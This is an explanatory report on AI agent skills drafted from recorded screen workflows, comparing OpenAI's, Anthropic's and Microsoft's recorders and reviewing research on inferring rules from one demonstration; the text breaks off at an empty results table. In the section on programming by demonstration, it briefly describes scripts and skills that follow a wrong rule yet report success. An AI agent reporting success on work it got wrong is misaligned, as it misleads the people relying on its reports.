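# Agent skills that non-experts make from recorded workflows: how they work, how they fail and how they are tested

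## What is an agent skill, and how does it differ from a macro or a script?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an artificial intelligence (AI) agent opens when it has a particular kind of task. The folder can also hold small programs and reference documents. Software developers wrote the early skills by hand, but since mid-2026 several AI assistants have let people make one by recording a task on their screen. Many of these people cannot read code, and few have practice judging instructions meant for a machine.

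Suppose a bookkeeper downloads supplier invoices from a web portal each week, enters them in a spreadsheet, and emails the manager any invoice over $500. The bookkeeper records the job in a week with 12 invoices. Two are over $500, and they are also the only two from one particular supplier. The recording fits the bookkeeper's real rule, but it fits equally well a rule to email the manager every invoice from that supplier.

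### Agents, tools and skills

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and on its own it only produces text. A tool is an action that the software around the model, called a harness, carries out on request, such as opening a web page, clicking a button, reading a file or sending an email. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to use with it, the harness performs the action and returns the result, and the model reads the result and picks the next step. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is done.

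*SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), treats a tool as a single action with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it, and a skill as a series of actions with conditions for starting and stopping. It also distinguishes skills from plans, which an agent makes for one task and then discards, and from stored memories, which record what happened but not how to act. In the bookkeeper's case, "send an email" is a tool, and the procedure for choosing which invoices to email is a skill.

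Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the format in October 2025. Its engineering post *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* likens building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Even then, users did not have to write the files themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* described a helper that asks about a person's workflow and generates the folder. In December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard so that other companies' agents could use the same folders, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documents its use in the coding agent Codex. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company handed the standard to a body under the Linux Foundation in October 2026, by which time more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it. The foundation's announcement, Jones's *Agent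 Skills*, reports a million skills on the public registry skills.sh and nearly 280 million installations. These are skills that people published for others, so the count would not include a bookkeeper's private recording.

### What is in the folder

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md, a plain text file. One for the invoice job could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: weekly-supplier-invoices
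description: Downloads the week's supplier invoices from the web portal, enters them in the invoice spreadsheet and emails the manager about large ones. Use when someone asks to process, enter or log supplier invoices.
---

# Weekly supplier invoices

1. Sign in to the supplier portal and open the Invoices page.
2. Download every invoice from the past seven days.
3. For each invoice, add a row to invoices.xlsx with the supplier,
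   invoice number, date and amount.
4. If the amount is over USD 500, email the invoice to the manager.
5. Report the number of downloads, new rows and emails.

If the spreadsheet already lists an invoice, skip it.
If you cannot read an amount, stop and ask.
```

The part between the dashed lines follows strict rules. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the text of the standard, allows only lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens in the name, which must match the folder's name. It also limits the description to 1,024 characters. The part below the second dashed line has no format rules. The $500 threshold, the instruction to skip duplicates and the point at which the agent should stop are ordinary sentences there, so the file is still valid if the author leaves one out.

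Small details of wording can matter in ways a newcomer would not guess. The sample uses "USD 500" instead of "$500" because two of Anthropic's products can treat a dollar sign followed by a digit as a blank, to be filled with a word the user types when starting the skill. In its guide, the company advises skill writers to put a backslash before the dollar sign or to avoid it.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so agents load a skill in three stages, which Agent Skills, the standard's website, calls discovery, activation and execution. At startup the harness shows the model the name and description of every installed skill, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the bookkeeper types "enter this week's invoices", the model compares the request with those descriptions and reads the whole SKILL.md of the skill that matches. The standard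 recommends keeping that file under 5,000 tokens. The model opens any other file in the folder, such as a list of supplier codes, only when a step calls for it. At startup, fifty installed skills therefore take up about as much room as one SKILL.md near the recommended limit.

The model decides whether to open a skill from its description alone. It might pass over a skill described only as "Helps with invoices", or wrongly open it for a question about an invoice that the firm is sending out. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment on 84 tasks in which every agent had good skills available. Agents did substantially worse when they had to choose which skills to load, and worse again when the right ones were mixed with irrelevant ones. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less of a problem. Their agents usually found the skills supplied with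 a task, and the remaining failures often came after the skills had been found. Someone with a few skills on clearly different subjects is probably closer to the situation in *SkillsBench*.

### Fixed clicks, fixed code and fresh interpretation

A macro is the older way to automate a task by doing it once. Microsoft's *Quick start* for Excel defines it as a recording of mouse clicks and keystrokes. Excel turns the recording into code, and according to Microsoft's *Automate tasks with the Macro Recorder*, it captures almost every move, including mistaken clicks. A macro recorded over a range of cells does not cover a row that someone adds later. If the bookkeeper had recorded the spreadsheet half of the job in the week with 12 invoices, the macro would miss a thirteenth invoice the following week. The recorder cannot capture a condition, so a user who wants one has to edit the code. The bookkeeper's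 macro would therefore contain two emails about two particular rows, but not the $500 condition.

A script is code that someone writes in advance, and it can contain the rule. A line that compares each amount with 500 gives the same answer for the same amount every time, whether there are 12 invoices or 200. Scripts usually fail because the web page changes. A script typically finds a button by a fixed identifier in the page's code, so it fails when the site's owner changes that identifier. A model can instead look for the button that downloads an invoice, even if its position or label has changed. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a website-testing system that works this way and recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

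A skill may behave differently from one run to the next even when its text hasn't changed. On each run, the model rereads the instructions and works out a new series of actions, and most products pick the model's words partly at random from the likely ones. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model.

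Yagubyan scored the runs in pairs. The first score compares the order of tool calls. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of calls into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from one. If one run made four calls and the other made the same four plus one more, the pair would score 0.8. This score averaged 0.87. The second score compares the values that the model passed to the tools, such as dates, names and search terms. It averaged 0.69 overall, 0.52 on deliberately vague requests and 0.72 on clear ones.

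Models succeeded 90.2% of the time on tasks where they used tools in a steady order, and 61.2% of the time on tasks where the order was less steady. Variation in the values did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is plausible for the phrasing of a search or a message, which made up much of what varied, but harder to accept for invoices, where the values include the amounts and the manager's address. In the sample skill, "amount" could mean the figure before or after tax, so an invoice for $480 plus $40 in tax might go to the manager one week while an identical one the next week might not. Newer models are likely to be steadier than the six in this study, but the skill would still leave unclear which figure the bookkeeper meant.

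When nothing on the screen changes, an agent's ability to adapt brings little benefit and makes the work slower and more expensive. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) compared a script with an agent on a job much like the bookkeeper's: log in to a medical laboratory's portal, find each patient, download the right reports and update a spreadsheet. Both handled the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.9% of the documents and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207, and each report cost 3 cents with the script and 19 cents with the agent. If one document took as long as one patient, a batch of 12 would take the script about three minutes and the agent about 41.

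This doesn't settle the choice for the bookkeeper, for two reasons. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, and current models would probably narrow the accuracy gap. The cost figures also leave out the work of writing the script, which the bookkeeper could not do. Without an agent, someone in that position would realistically keep entering invoices by hand.

A skill can combine the two approaches, because its folder may include scripts. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation recommends written instructions where a step needs flexibility and code where it needs reliability. When the model runs a bundled script, the code executes exactly as written and the model receives only its output. The invoice skill could include a short script that takes a list of amounts and returns those over 500, so that the comparison would never vary. The model would still have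 to read the amounts off the invoices, decide to run the script and act on the answer, and the script would not correct an error in any of those steps. The bookkeeper would also have code that he or she could not check.

### Measuring what a skill adds

Suppose an agent with the invoice skill gets the whole job right in eight runs out of ten. That figure alone doesn't show that the skill helped, because the same agent might have managed eight without it. Researchers therefore use a paired comparison, in which they run the same agent on the same task with and without the skill and take the difference between the results.

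The SkillsBench study, by Li and colleagues, is the main model for the method. It has 87 tasks, each with a program that marks the result pass or fail. Each attempt at a task starts in a fresh, identical copy of the computing environment with the same written request, and only access to the skills differs. The agent attempts each task three times under each condition, since a single run could succeed or fail by luck. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills prepared by people who knew the subject raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, so one agent's result doesn't reliably predict another's. On office tasks, the group nearest to bookkeeping, the average rose from 40.5% to 53.0%.

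Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain, because a strong agent has less room to improve. This is the gain divided by the share of attempts that failed without the skill. In one harness, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 51.5% to 67.3%. That is a gain of 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, or a normalized gain of about 33%.

A fair test of the invoice skill would need the same care with the baseline. Both runs should start from the same copy of the portal and the same spreadsheet, and both requests should mention the $500 rule. If only the skill contained the rule, the agent without the skill would fail because it lacked a fact that the bookkeeper could have typed in one sentence, and the comparison would make the skill look better than it is.

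## How do current products turn a recorded task into a skill?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each released a tool that records a person doing a job on a computer and drafts a skill from the recording. In all three, the person demonstrates the job once, a language model turns the demonstration into a general written procedure (a step called skill induction), and an agent later carries out that procedure with its own tools. The agent follows the text rather than replaying the recorded clicks as an Excel macro would, so if the model misreads the recording or leaves something out, the agent repeats the error on every run.

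The products differ in what they capture, where they send it, and how much of the draft a person sees before it becomes a working skill.

### OpenAI's Record & Replay

OpenAI released Record & Replay on June 18, 2026, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Business* (2026). It is part of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Codex had its own app at the time and moved into the ChatGPT desktop app in July.

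OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Record & Replay*, describes the steps. The bookkeeper opens the Plugins page, chooses "Record a skill" from a menu and gets a suggested prompt, to which they can add an explanation of the job. After sending the prompt and giving permission to record, the bookkeeper does the week's invoices as usual. The recording runs until the bookkeeper stops it from the menu bar or tells Codex that the job is done.

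OpenAI advises people to state their goal, and any inputs that may vary, in the prompt before they start. Its guide doesn't mention spoken narration, so the prompt is the natural place to explain why steps differ. If the bookkeeper writes there that invoices over $500 go to the manager, Codex doesn't have to infer why two of the twelve went out by email. OpenAI also suggests refining the draft after the recording with preferences that the screen didn't show, such as naming conventions, default values and decision points.

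During the recording, Codex observes "the actions and window content needed to learn the workflow." OpenAI doesn't explain in the guide whether this means continuous video or single images, where processing happens, or how long it keeps the material. It advises people to use realistic inputs and to avoid secrets and sensitive data. A bookkeeper who records a real week's work will find it hard to do both, since supplier invoices often include bank details.

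When the recording ends, Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use the procedure, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the invoice job, the input might be a range of dates, and the check might be that the number of new rows in the spreadsheet matches the number of invoices the agent downloaded. That check would catch a missing invoice but not an email sent for the wrong reason.

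OpenAI promised an "inspectable, editable skill" in its launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, so the bookkeeper can read the draft and ask for changes. But the guide goes straight from drafting and optional refinement to using the skill, with no step where the user must open the text and approve it.

To replay the job, the bookkeeper starts a new conversation, asks Codex to use the skill and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the new dates. Codex then uses the tools it has, which can include browser actions, plugins that connect it to other services, and Computer Use, which lets it see the screen, click and type. Company administrators can restrict these tools, and since September they have been able to block particular websites and desktop apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A skill that worked for the person who recorded it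 could therefore fail on a colleague's more restricted account.

At launch, Record & Replay ran only on Macs, and OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. The feature needs Computer Use, but that doesn't explain the limits, because Computer Use had come to Windows in May and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task*, to the EU on June 16, two days before Record & Replay appeared. The limits probably still hold in December 2026, since neither OpenAI's enterprise notes up to October 26 nor the list of Codex changes up to November 18 in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions a wider release.

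### Anthropic's Record a skill

Anthropic followed in July with Record a skill, a feature of Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app where the model works through longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, Claude receives a video of the screen, the user's clicks and typing, and everything the user says unless the microphone is off, which is a fuller recording than OpenAI's guide describes. The recording includes whatever else is on the screen, so Anthropic tells users to close other files and conversations first and not to type passwords.

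The bookkeeper starts recording from the + button in Cowork or from the Skills page, and a small bar counts the steps during the recording. Anthropic recommends talking through the work, because narration can explain what the screen doesn't show, such as why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. In the invoice job, both emails go out for invoices from the same supplier, so the screen alone fits a rule based on supplier as well as one based on amount. If the bookkeeper says, "this one is over 500, so the manager needs to see it," the recording fits the amount rule better.

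A recording can last about ten minutes, after which it stops and the app sends Claude everything captured so far, as if the user had clicked Done. A countdown appears in the last minute, and the user can discard the recording while it is still running. Twelve invoices in ten minutes leaves 50 seconds for each. A bookkeeper who works more slowly, or who saves the emails for the end, could run out of time before the first email. Claude would then receive a demonstration that looks complete but leaves out emailing the manager. It would be safer to record a short batch that includes one large invoice.

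After reviewing the recording, Claude shows a proposal card. If the skill is new, the card is labeled NEW and has two buttons, Save and Dismiss. The skill's text is hidden under a heading called Content until the user expands it, which appears to be optional.

If the recording overlaps with a skill that the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. Suppose the bookkeeper makes a second recording in a week when a different supplier sends a large invoice. The card would show that the proposal is based on the existing invoice skill, with buttons for Update and Dismiss. People can therefore correct a skill by demonstrating the job again, without editing any text. But the new version could drop a working instruction that didn't come up in the second recording, such as the one about skipping duplicates. Anthropic's guide doesn't mention whether changed lines are marked, so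 the bookkeeper may have to compare the old and new texts to see if anything is missing.

Anthropic keeps screenshots but not the video or audio. The user can view them inside the Cowork task that produced the skill, and deleting the task removes them. The bookkeeper's screenshots would show supplier invoices, which is a good reason to delete them. But they are also the only remaining record of the demonstration, so without them the bookkeeper could no longer compare the skill with its source.

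A saved skill works like any other skill in Claude, and its owner can edit, share or delete it. Anthropic's guide limits the description to 200 characters, far fewer than the open standard allows. The sample description in the invoice skill above has 205 characters, so it would need to be slightly shorter.

As of August 2026, Record a skill worked only on a Mac and only for subscribers to the Pro, Max and Team plans. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations* listed the same plans when the feature came out. Windows users and people on the Free and Enterprise plans could still use skills, but they had to make them another way. Anthropic may have widened access since August.

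### Microsoft's Skill Recorder

Skill Recorder is a separate open-source program that makes skills for three of Microsoft's agent products: Scout, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio. CodeKK's *skill-recorder* reproduces Microsoft's description of the program, which is much more detailed than either of the other companies' guides. Skill Recorder is the hardest of the three tools for a newcomer to install. The user copies a command from the release page into PowerShell or Terminal, and the command downloads what it needs and builds the program on the user's computer. Microsoft explains how to inspect the installation script first, but this is little help to a person who can't read code.

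The program records screen video and keeps still images from it, mainly when something on the screen changes. It also logs clicks, switches between windows, short previews of copied text and, on a Mac, the addresses of web pages. These events help the model connect one action to the next. If the bookkeeper copies an invoice number from the portal and pastes it into the spreadsheet, the model can use the preview of the copied text to connect the two steps. The user can also narrate the task, and a speech recognition model on their computer turns the narration into text.

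Nothing leaves the computer during the recording. When the user clicks Analyze, the program sends the event log, selected images and the text of the narration to an AI provider, and it can mask secrets and personal details that it detects. In August, *Tools Streamline Creation of Reusable Skills, Scheduled Automations for AI Agents* (Smith, 2026) reported that this material went to GitHub, whose Copilot service did the analysis. By December, users could instead connect their own account with OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. The saved recording stays on the computer, but how long the material sent for analysis is kept depends on the provider.

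The analysis produces one sentence stating the overall intent, and an ordered list of steps that the user can edit, reorder, add to or cut before the skill is created. Neither of the other guides describes a stage like this. For example, if the model has written "email the invoices from this supplier to the manager," the bookkeeper can change it to "email invoices over $500 to the manager" without knowing what a SKILL.md file is.

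The list describes one session. After the person approves it, Skill Recorder generalizes from it to build either a skill, which an agent runs on request, or an automation, which runs the same procedure on a schedule or after some event. In Microsoft's example, a recording of one form being submitted can teach an agent to submit all of them. A person could therefore approve a completely accurate list and still get a skill that generalizes from it wrongly.

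A button called Review SKILL.md shows a skill's full text before installation. The text is read-only, so to change it, a user edits the plan behind it and generates a new preview. Microsoft notes that the preview doesn't guarantee security, and users can install the skill without opening it. The description mentions this preview only for skills, although automations are more likely to run unattended.

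The agent may later do the job in a way the bookkeeper wouldn't recognize. With both skills and automations, it uses its built-in tools where it can instead of clicking on the screen. It might fetch a web page without opening a browser, or write rows directly into the spreadsheet file. This is often faster and less fragile, because the agent doesn't have to find buttons, but the bookkeeper can't judge a run by whether the usual windows open in the usual order.

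Skill Recorder also accepts an existing video of up to 15 minutes, such as a downloaded recording of a demonstration in a Teams meeting. This lets someone who doesn't know the job make a skill from a recording of someone who does. However, the model gets less information from a video because it has no log of events, and the model can't recover copied text that never appeared on the screen.

This product runs on more systems than the other two. Microsoft develops it mainly for the Mac but also supports Windows 11 and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Users need either a GitHub account with access to Copilot or a paid key from a model provider. The program is changing quickly. Smith described version 0.4.2 in August, and by December Microsoft was giving advice on upgrading from version 0.8.0.

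### The three side by side

| | OpenAI Record & Replay | Anthropic Record a skill | Microsoft Skill Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures | Actions and window content | Screen video, clicks, typing, optional voice | Screen images, clicks, window switches, copied text, optional voice |
| Processing | Location not stated | Claude receives the recording | On the computer until the user clicks Analyze, then at an AI provider |
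| What remains | Not stated | Screenshots, until the user deletes the task | Recording on the user's computer |
| Before saving | Draft that the user can read and refine | Card with Save, Update or Dismiss; text on expanding | Editable list of steps, then optional read-only text |
| Replay | On request, with the values that changed | Like any other Claude skill | On request, or as a scheduled or triggered automation |
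| Availability | Mac; not in the EEA, UK or Switzerland at launch, and no wider release listed by mid-November 2026 | Mac; Pro, Max and Team plans (August 2026) | Mac, Windows 11 and Ubuntu (December 2026) |

For the bookkeeper, the most useful differences are the narration in Anthropic's and Microsoft's tools and the editable list in Microsoft's, because each gives the bookkeeper a chance to state the $500 rule. OpenAI's opening prompt does too, but only if the bookkeeper thinks of the rule in advance. People who have done a job for years often don't think to mention such a rule, and seeing the wrong rule in a list may remind them better than an empty prompt would.

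None of the three sequences includes a trial run before the user saves or installs the skill. The bookkeeper doesn't see how the instructions work until the agent first follows them, possibly on the next week's real invoices.

### Skills that nobody set out to record

OpenAI also released Computer History for the Mac in August 2026, a feature that can suggest skills based on a person's ordinary work. It logs what people do in the apps and websites they choose to include. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between apps and the text that apps make available to accessibility software. ChatGPT turns these events into short summaries on a timeline, and some entries include a suggested skill or automation based on repeated work. Computer History replaced an experiment called Chronicle, which took screenshots. 9to5Mac reported that Computer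 History captures no screenshots, screen video or sound, and that it leaves out private browsing.

A log like this could hold evidence that a single recording lacks. Two months of the bookkeeper's history might include large invoices from several suppliers and small ones from the supplier in the original recording, which together would disprove the supplier rule. But people don't narrate their ordinary work. Nobody chose those weeks as good examples either, so the log would also include any shortcuts the bookkeeper took when busy.

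Computer History is off until the user turns it on, and in company accounts an administrator must allow it first. OpenAI launched it for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers outside the EEA, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A week later, on August 20, OpenAI made it available to Business and Enterprise users in those regions too. The same notes list no such extension for Record & Replay, so a firm in Paris could get suggestions based on its employees' daily work but had no announced way to record a skill on purpose.

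Google's released product doesn't use recordings. *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks* (Tokuno, 2026) announced on September 30 that skills would replace Gems, the customized assistants Google had offered in its Gemini app since 2024. To use a Gem, people had to open its own chat window. They can call up a skill in any chat and combine it with other skills (Pathak, 2026, *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*). Free accounts also get skills, according to *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access* (Li, 2026). The bookkeeper could write an invoice skill in Gemini or ask Gemini to help, but would have to describe the job in words.

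Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is also available now. Instead of using a human demonstration, it saves procedures from its own trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. If the agent emailed the wrong invoices and nobody corrected it, the mistake could become part of the saved procedure. A person's recording also has gaps, but it shows someone who knows the job doing it.

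Google may be working on something similar for Gemini, but has not released it. The evidence is one user notice in the code of version 17.80.13 of the Google app: "Gemini created this skill based on your previous chats." Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) reported it on December 2 in *Gemini could soon proactively create skills based on your past chats*. They found no way to switch the feature on, and Google may never ship it. Gemini already applies existing skills on its own when one seems relevant to a request. If Google added automatic creation without a review step, people could start getting answers shaped by instructions they had neither written nor seen. The code doesn't show whether there would be such a step.

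## Can a general procedure be learned from one demonstration?

A recording shows what a person did on one occasion, and many general rules could have led to the same actions. A language model can often guess the right rule because it has learned a lot about ordinary office work, but nothing in the recording confirms the guess. Experiments from 2026 show that models can turn one recording into instructions that help an agent. The experiments are weaker evidence that a model can find an unstated rule, because the agents usually received the rule in words as well.

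### Three rules that fit one recording

Say that the two invoices the bookkeeper emailed were for $620 and $910, both from a supplier called Northgate, and that the largest of the other ten was for $430. The bookkeeper was following the $500 rule. Someone who emailed every Northgate invoice, or the two largest invoices each week, would have produced the same recording. The following week, the three rules lead to different emails:

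| Next week's invoices | Over $500 | From Northgate | The two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corley, $1,150 | Email | No email | Email |
| Birch, $760 | Email | No email | Email |
| Aldine, $540 | Email | No email | No email |
| Northgate, $180 | No email | Email | No email |
| Eight others, all under $400 | No email | No email | No email |

With the Northgate rule, the manager would get one small invoice and none of the three large ones. With the two-largest rule, the manager would miss only the $540 invoice, an error that is less likely to be noticed. That rule also gives the right result in any week with exactly two invoices over $500, so the skill could run for weeks before its first mistake.

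A good model would probably guess that the amount matters, but the recording doesn't show the exact cutoff. Any figure from $430 to just under $620 fits, and an office might use $450, $500 or $600.

### How to separate the rules

Narration is the easiest remedy, but it has to be precise. "This is a big one, so the manager needs to see it" makes the Northgate rule unlikely but does not rule out the two-largest rule or specify the cutoff. "This one is over 500" settles all three points.

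A second demonstration eliminates only the rules that would have led to different actions from the bookkeeper's that week. If the bookkeeper recorded the week in the table, the recording would contradict both wrong rules and narrow the cutoff to between $430 and $540. Another week with two large invoices, both from Northgate, would eliminate neither wrong rule. Recording an unusual week is therefore better than recording several similar ones.

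Even two examples can fit many different programs. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, studied small programs that a computer infers from examples. In their image-editing tasks, an average of about 1,100 candidate programs still fit after two examples. They give the example of Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show this, but her edit also fits several other rules, such as blurring everyone who isn't smiling or everyone who isn't blonde.

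Their tool, Socrates, looks for a situation in which the candidates give different results and turns it into a multiple-choice question. For the invoice skill, the question could be: "Northgate sends an invoice for $180, and other suppliers send invoices for $540, $760 and $1,150. Which should go to the manager?" The choices would be the three largest, only the Northgate invoice, the two largest, or none of these.

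Barnaby and colleagues score a question by the share of candidates that its least helpful answer would eliminate. If *H* is the set of candidates and *Hᵢ* is the subset that matches answer *i*, the score is 1 − max |*Hᵢ*| / |*H*|. If the three invoice rules are the only candidates, each of the first three answers leaves one rule, so the question scores 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. A yes-or-no question about the $540 invoice alone would score 1/3, because "no" would leave two rules. The tool also penalizes complicated questions, since people have to understand them.

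With a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates, which asks multiple-choice questions, found the intended program in all 157 test tasks. Older methods, which ask the user to supply the correct result for a chosen input, found it in 76% to 86%. The researchers also tried both kinds of question on 18 computer science students, who correctly answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of those that asked them to supply a result.

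Those error rates add up over several questions. On tasks that involved rearranging tables, the students answered 93.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Socrates needed an average of 4.4 questions per task. If mistakes are independent, a user would answer every question in a task correctly only about three times in four. People without the students' training might do worse.

Socrates can find the disagreements because its candidates are programs in a restricted language, which a computer can compare exactly. The sentences in a SKILL.md file can't be compared that way. A language model could still write a useful question about them, but the choices might not cover every rival rule, and it might not write a question at all. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) cites research, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which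 models didn't detect ambiguous instructions or write questions about them by default. Newer models may do better.

### The older field of programming by demonstration

Researchers have worked on this problem for decades under the name programming by demonstration (PBD). In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter of the 1993 book *Watch What I Do*, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby explain that whenever a user selects an object, the computer has to infer why the user chose it. In their example, a user draws the last pillar of an arch and makes it 40 pixels wide. They list six valid descriptions of that width, including "40 pixels", a third of the pillar's height and the width of the first pillar. All six fit this drawing, but they can give different widths in another. For example, if the pillars were 150 pixels high, a third of the height would be 50 pixels, not 40.

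A choice can also depend on several conditions at once, such as selecting New England customers with small orders. Exceptions are even harder to demonstrate, such as choosing an object because it is *not* red. A system called Turvy let users explain such choices aloud during the demonstration, much as Anthropic's and Microsoft's recorders now accept narration.

Cypher and colleagues also describe what makes a demonstration good for teaching. One condition is that it shows all the work. If the example text is already bold, a user who wants bold italics will only click Italic, and the recording will lack a step. Similarly, if the portal already shows the past seven days, the bookkeeper has no reason to set the dates, and the resulting skill might download whatever period the portal shows next time. The demonstration should also follow a consistent order and contain no mistakes or irrelevant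 actions. Few people recording an ordinary workday would meet all these conditions.

Earlier systems dealt with ambiguity in one of two ways. According to *ValiAssist* (2026), FlashFill and SMARTedit ranked the programs that fit the examples, while Wrangler and SUGILITE showed previews or asked the user to confirm. Ranking takes less effort from the user, but a wrong first choice can go unnoticed.

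*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) drew lessons from three programming-by-demonstration systems built at IBM and elsewhere, none of which had come into wide use. Users would rarely give more than a handful of examples, but the number of possible programs was infinite. SMARTedit, a text editor, kept a set of all the programs that fit the examples so far and removed any that a new example contradicted. One mistake by the user could empty the set and force them to start again.

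Sheepdog learned computer repairs from recordings of experts, but it produced a statistical model that nobody could read. System administrators worried that a procedure might wipe a client's hard disk, so even 99% accuracy would not have won their trust. CoScripter wrote its steps as plain text that users could edit. When it misread one step, the later steps usually went wrong too, but it could still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice the mistake.

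Language models ease several of these problems. Cypher and colleagues wanted systems to have general world knowledge, such as the days of the week, and a model has far more than that. It can identify an invoice total, detect that a click was probably a mistake, and interpret an explanation in words. People seem to find it natural to combine a demonstration with words. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), study participants did a task once by hand and then asked in words for the general version. A skill is also easier to correct than SMARTedit's programs were, because its owner can change a sentence without giving new examples.

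However, world knowledge can't supply facts about one particular office. If the manager wanted every Northgate invoice, perhaps because of a dispute with that supplier, a model's knowledge of typical approval limits would lead it to the wrong rule. Most people still want to record a job only once. A skill that contains the wrong rule can run to the end and report success, as CoScripter's scripts did.

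### What one recording adds

A demonstration helps most when the written request is vague. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks in Google Slides, with and without a recorded list of actions. On 43 loosely worded tasks, such as adding a question-and-answer slide at the end, the agent passed 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of actions, and 90.7% when software first grouped the actions under headings such as "Select title element". Only the difference between 76.7% and 90.7% was statistically significant. On 42 precisely worded tasks, demonstrations made no significant difference in any format.

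The demonstrations sometimes made the agent perform worse. In two of the precisely worded tasks, the agent succeeded every time without a demonstration and failed every time with one. The recordings contained colors or coordinates that didn't suit the task, which apparently misled the agent. The bookkeeper's skill could fail in the same way if the model copied the date range or the number of invoices from the recorded week into the general instructions.

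Procedures written from a recording can also be much worse than an expert's. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LegacyWorld* on 28 tasks in Windows programs, including payroll and patient records. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one set of instructions, each from a single video of an expert doing the task correctly. The other set drew on the knowledge of people who knew the software. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 tasks correctly with the expert-written instructions but only 14 with those written from video. Three other models each completed five to seven fewer tasks with the instructions from video. The remaining two completed no more than three tasks with either set.

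Most of the extra failures were harmless. Opus left the records in a wrong state or gave a wrong answer in three tasks with each set of instructions, while its harmless failures rose from three to eleven. Each agent tried each task only once, so the figures are rough, but four of the six models did worse by a similar amount.

The recordings in this study consisted only of video with highlighted clicks, with no keyboard log or narration, so shortcuts and off-screen typing could be missing. But the test was easier than the bookkeeper's situation in one respect, because the researchers supplied the goal, the variable inputs and the form of the answer separately, and the model only had to reconstruct the steps.

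### Work2Skill: 350 recordings turned into skills

A much larger test, published in October, had better results. *Work2Skill* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and four other institutions, combines a recorder, a collection of demonstrations and a method for turning the demonstrations into skills.

The recorder captures screen video, mouse and keyboard events and, where available, the accessibility tree, an app's description of its buttons and fields for tools such as screen readers. It places them all on the video's timeline. A click gives only a position on the screen, so the recorder looks for the control at that position and saves an entry such as "Left Click push button - Calendar", with its time in the video and usually a link to a still image. The matching relies partly on timing and can be wrong, and some apps describe their controls poorly.

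The researchers used the recorder to collect 350 demonstrations, totaling about eight and a half hours. Sixty-four were of tasks from MyPCBench, a set of personal and office jobs, and 286 were of tasks from OSWorld-Verified, which covers general computer use. A typical demonstration lasted one or two minutes. The researchers discarded recordings that missed an important step or ended in the wrong state, but nobody would check the bookkeeper's recording this way.

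To write a skill, a model first reads a written description of the original task. It then consults parts of the recording as questions arise, instead of loading it all at once. If it can't tell what a click did, for example, it can open an image of the button and then a later moment in the video. It can also return to the recording after writing a draft. In one run, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls, looked at 22 images and sampled the two-and-a-half-minute video twice to write a skill for booking a restaurant.

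Under its instructions, the model should replace names, dates and other details specific to the demonstration with general descriptions, but keep thresholds, calculations, required order and stopping conditions. If the evidence leaves something unclear, the model should add a step for the agent to check it or state the limitation. For the invoice job, the date range should become an input and the $500 cutoff should stay. The model can keep the cutoff only if it has already inferred that the bookkeeper was using one.

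The model never ran a skill while writing it and received no test results to revise it with. A final automatic step checked the format of each file and whether the model had reread it, but not whether the procedure was correct, so an invoice skill with the Northgate rule would have passed.

The researchers then gave four models the skills that each had written, and compared their scores with and without them. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit:

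| Model | MyPCBench | OSWorld-Verified, 286 tasks | MyPCBench with changed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
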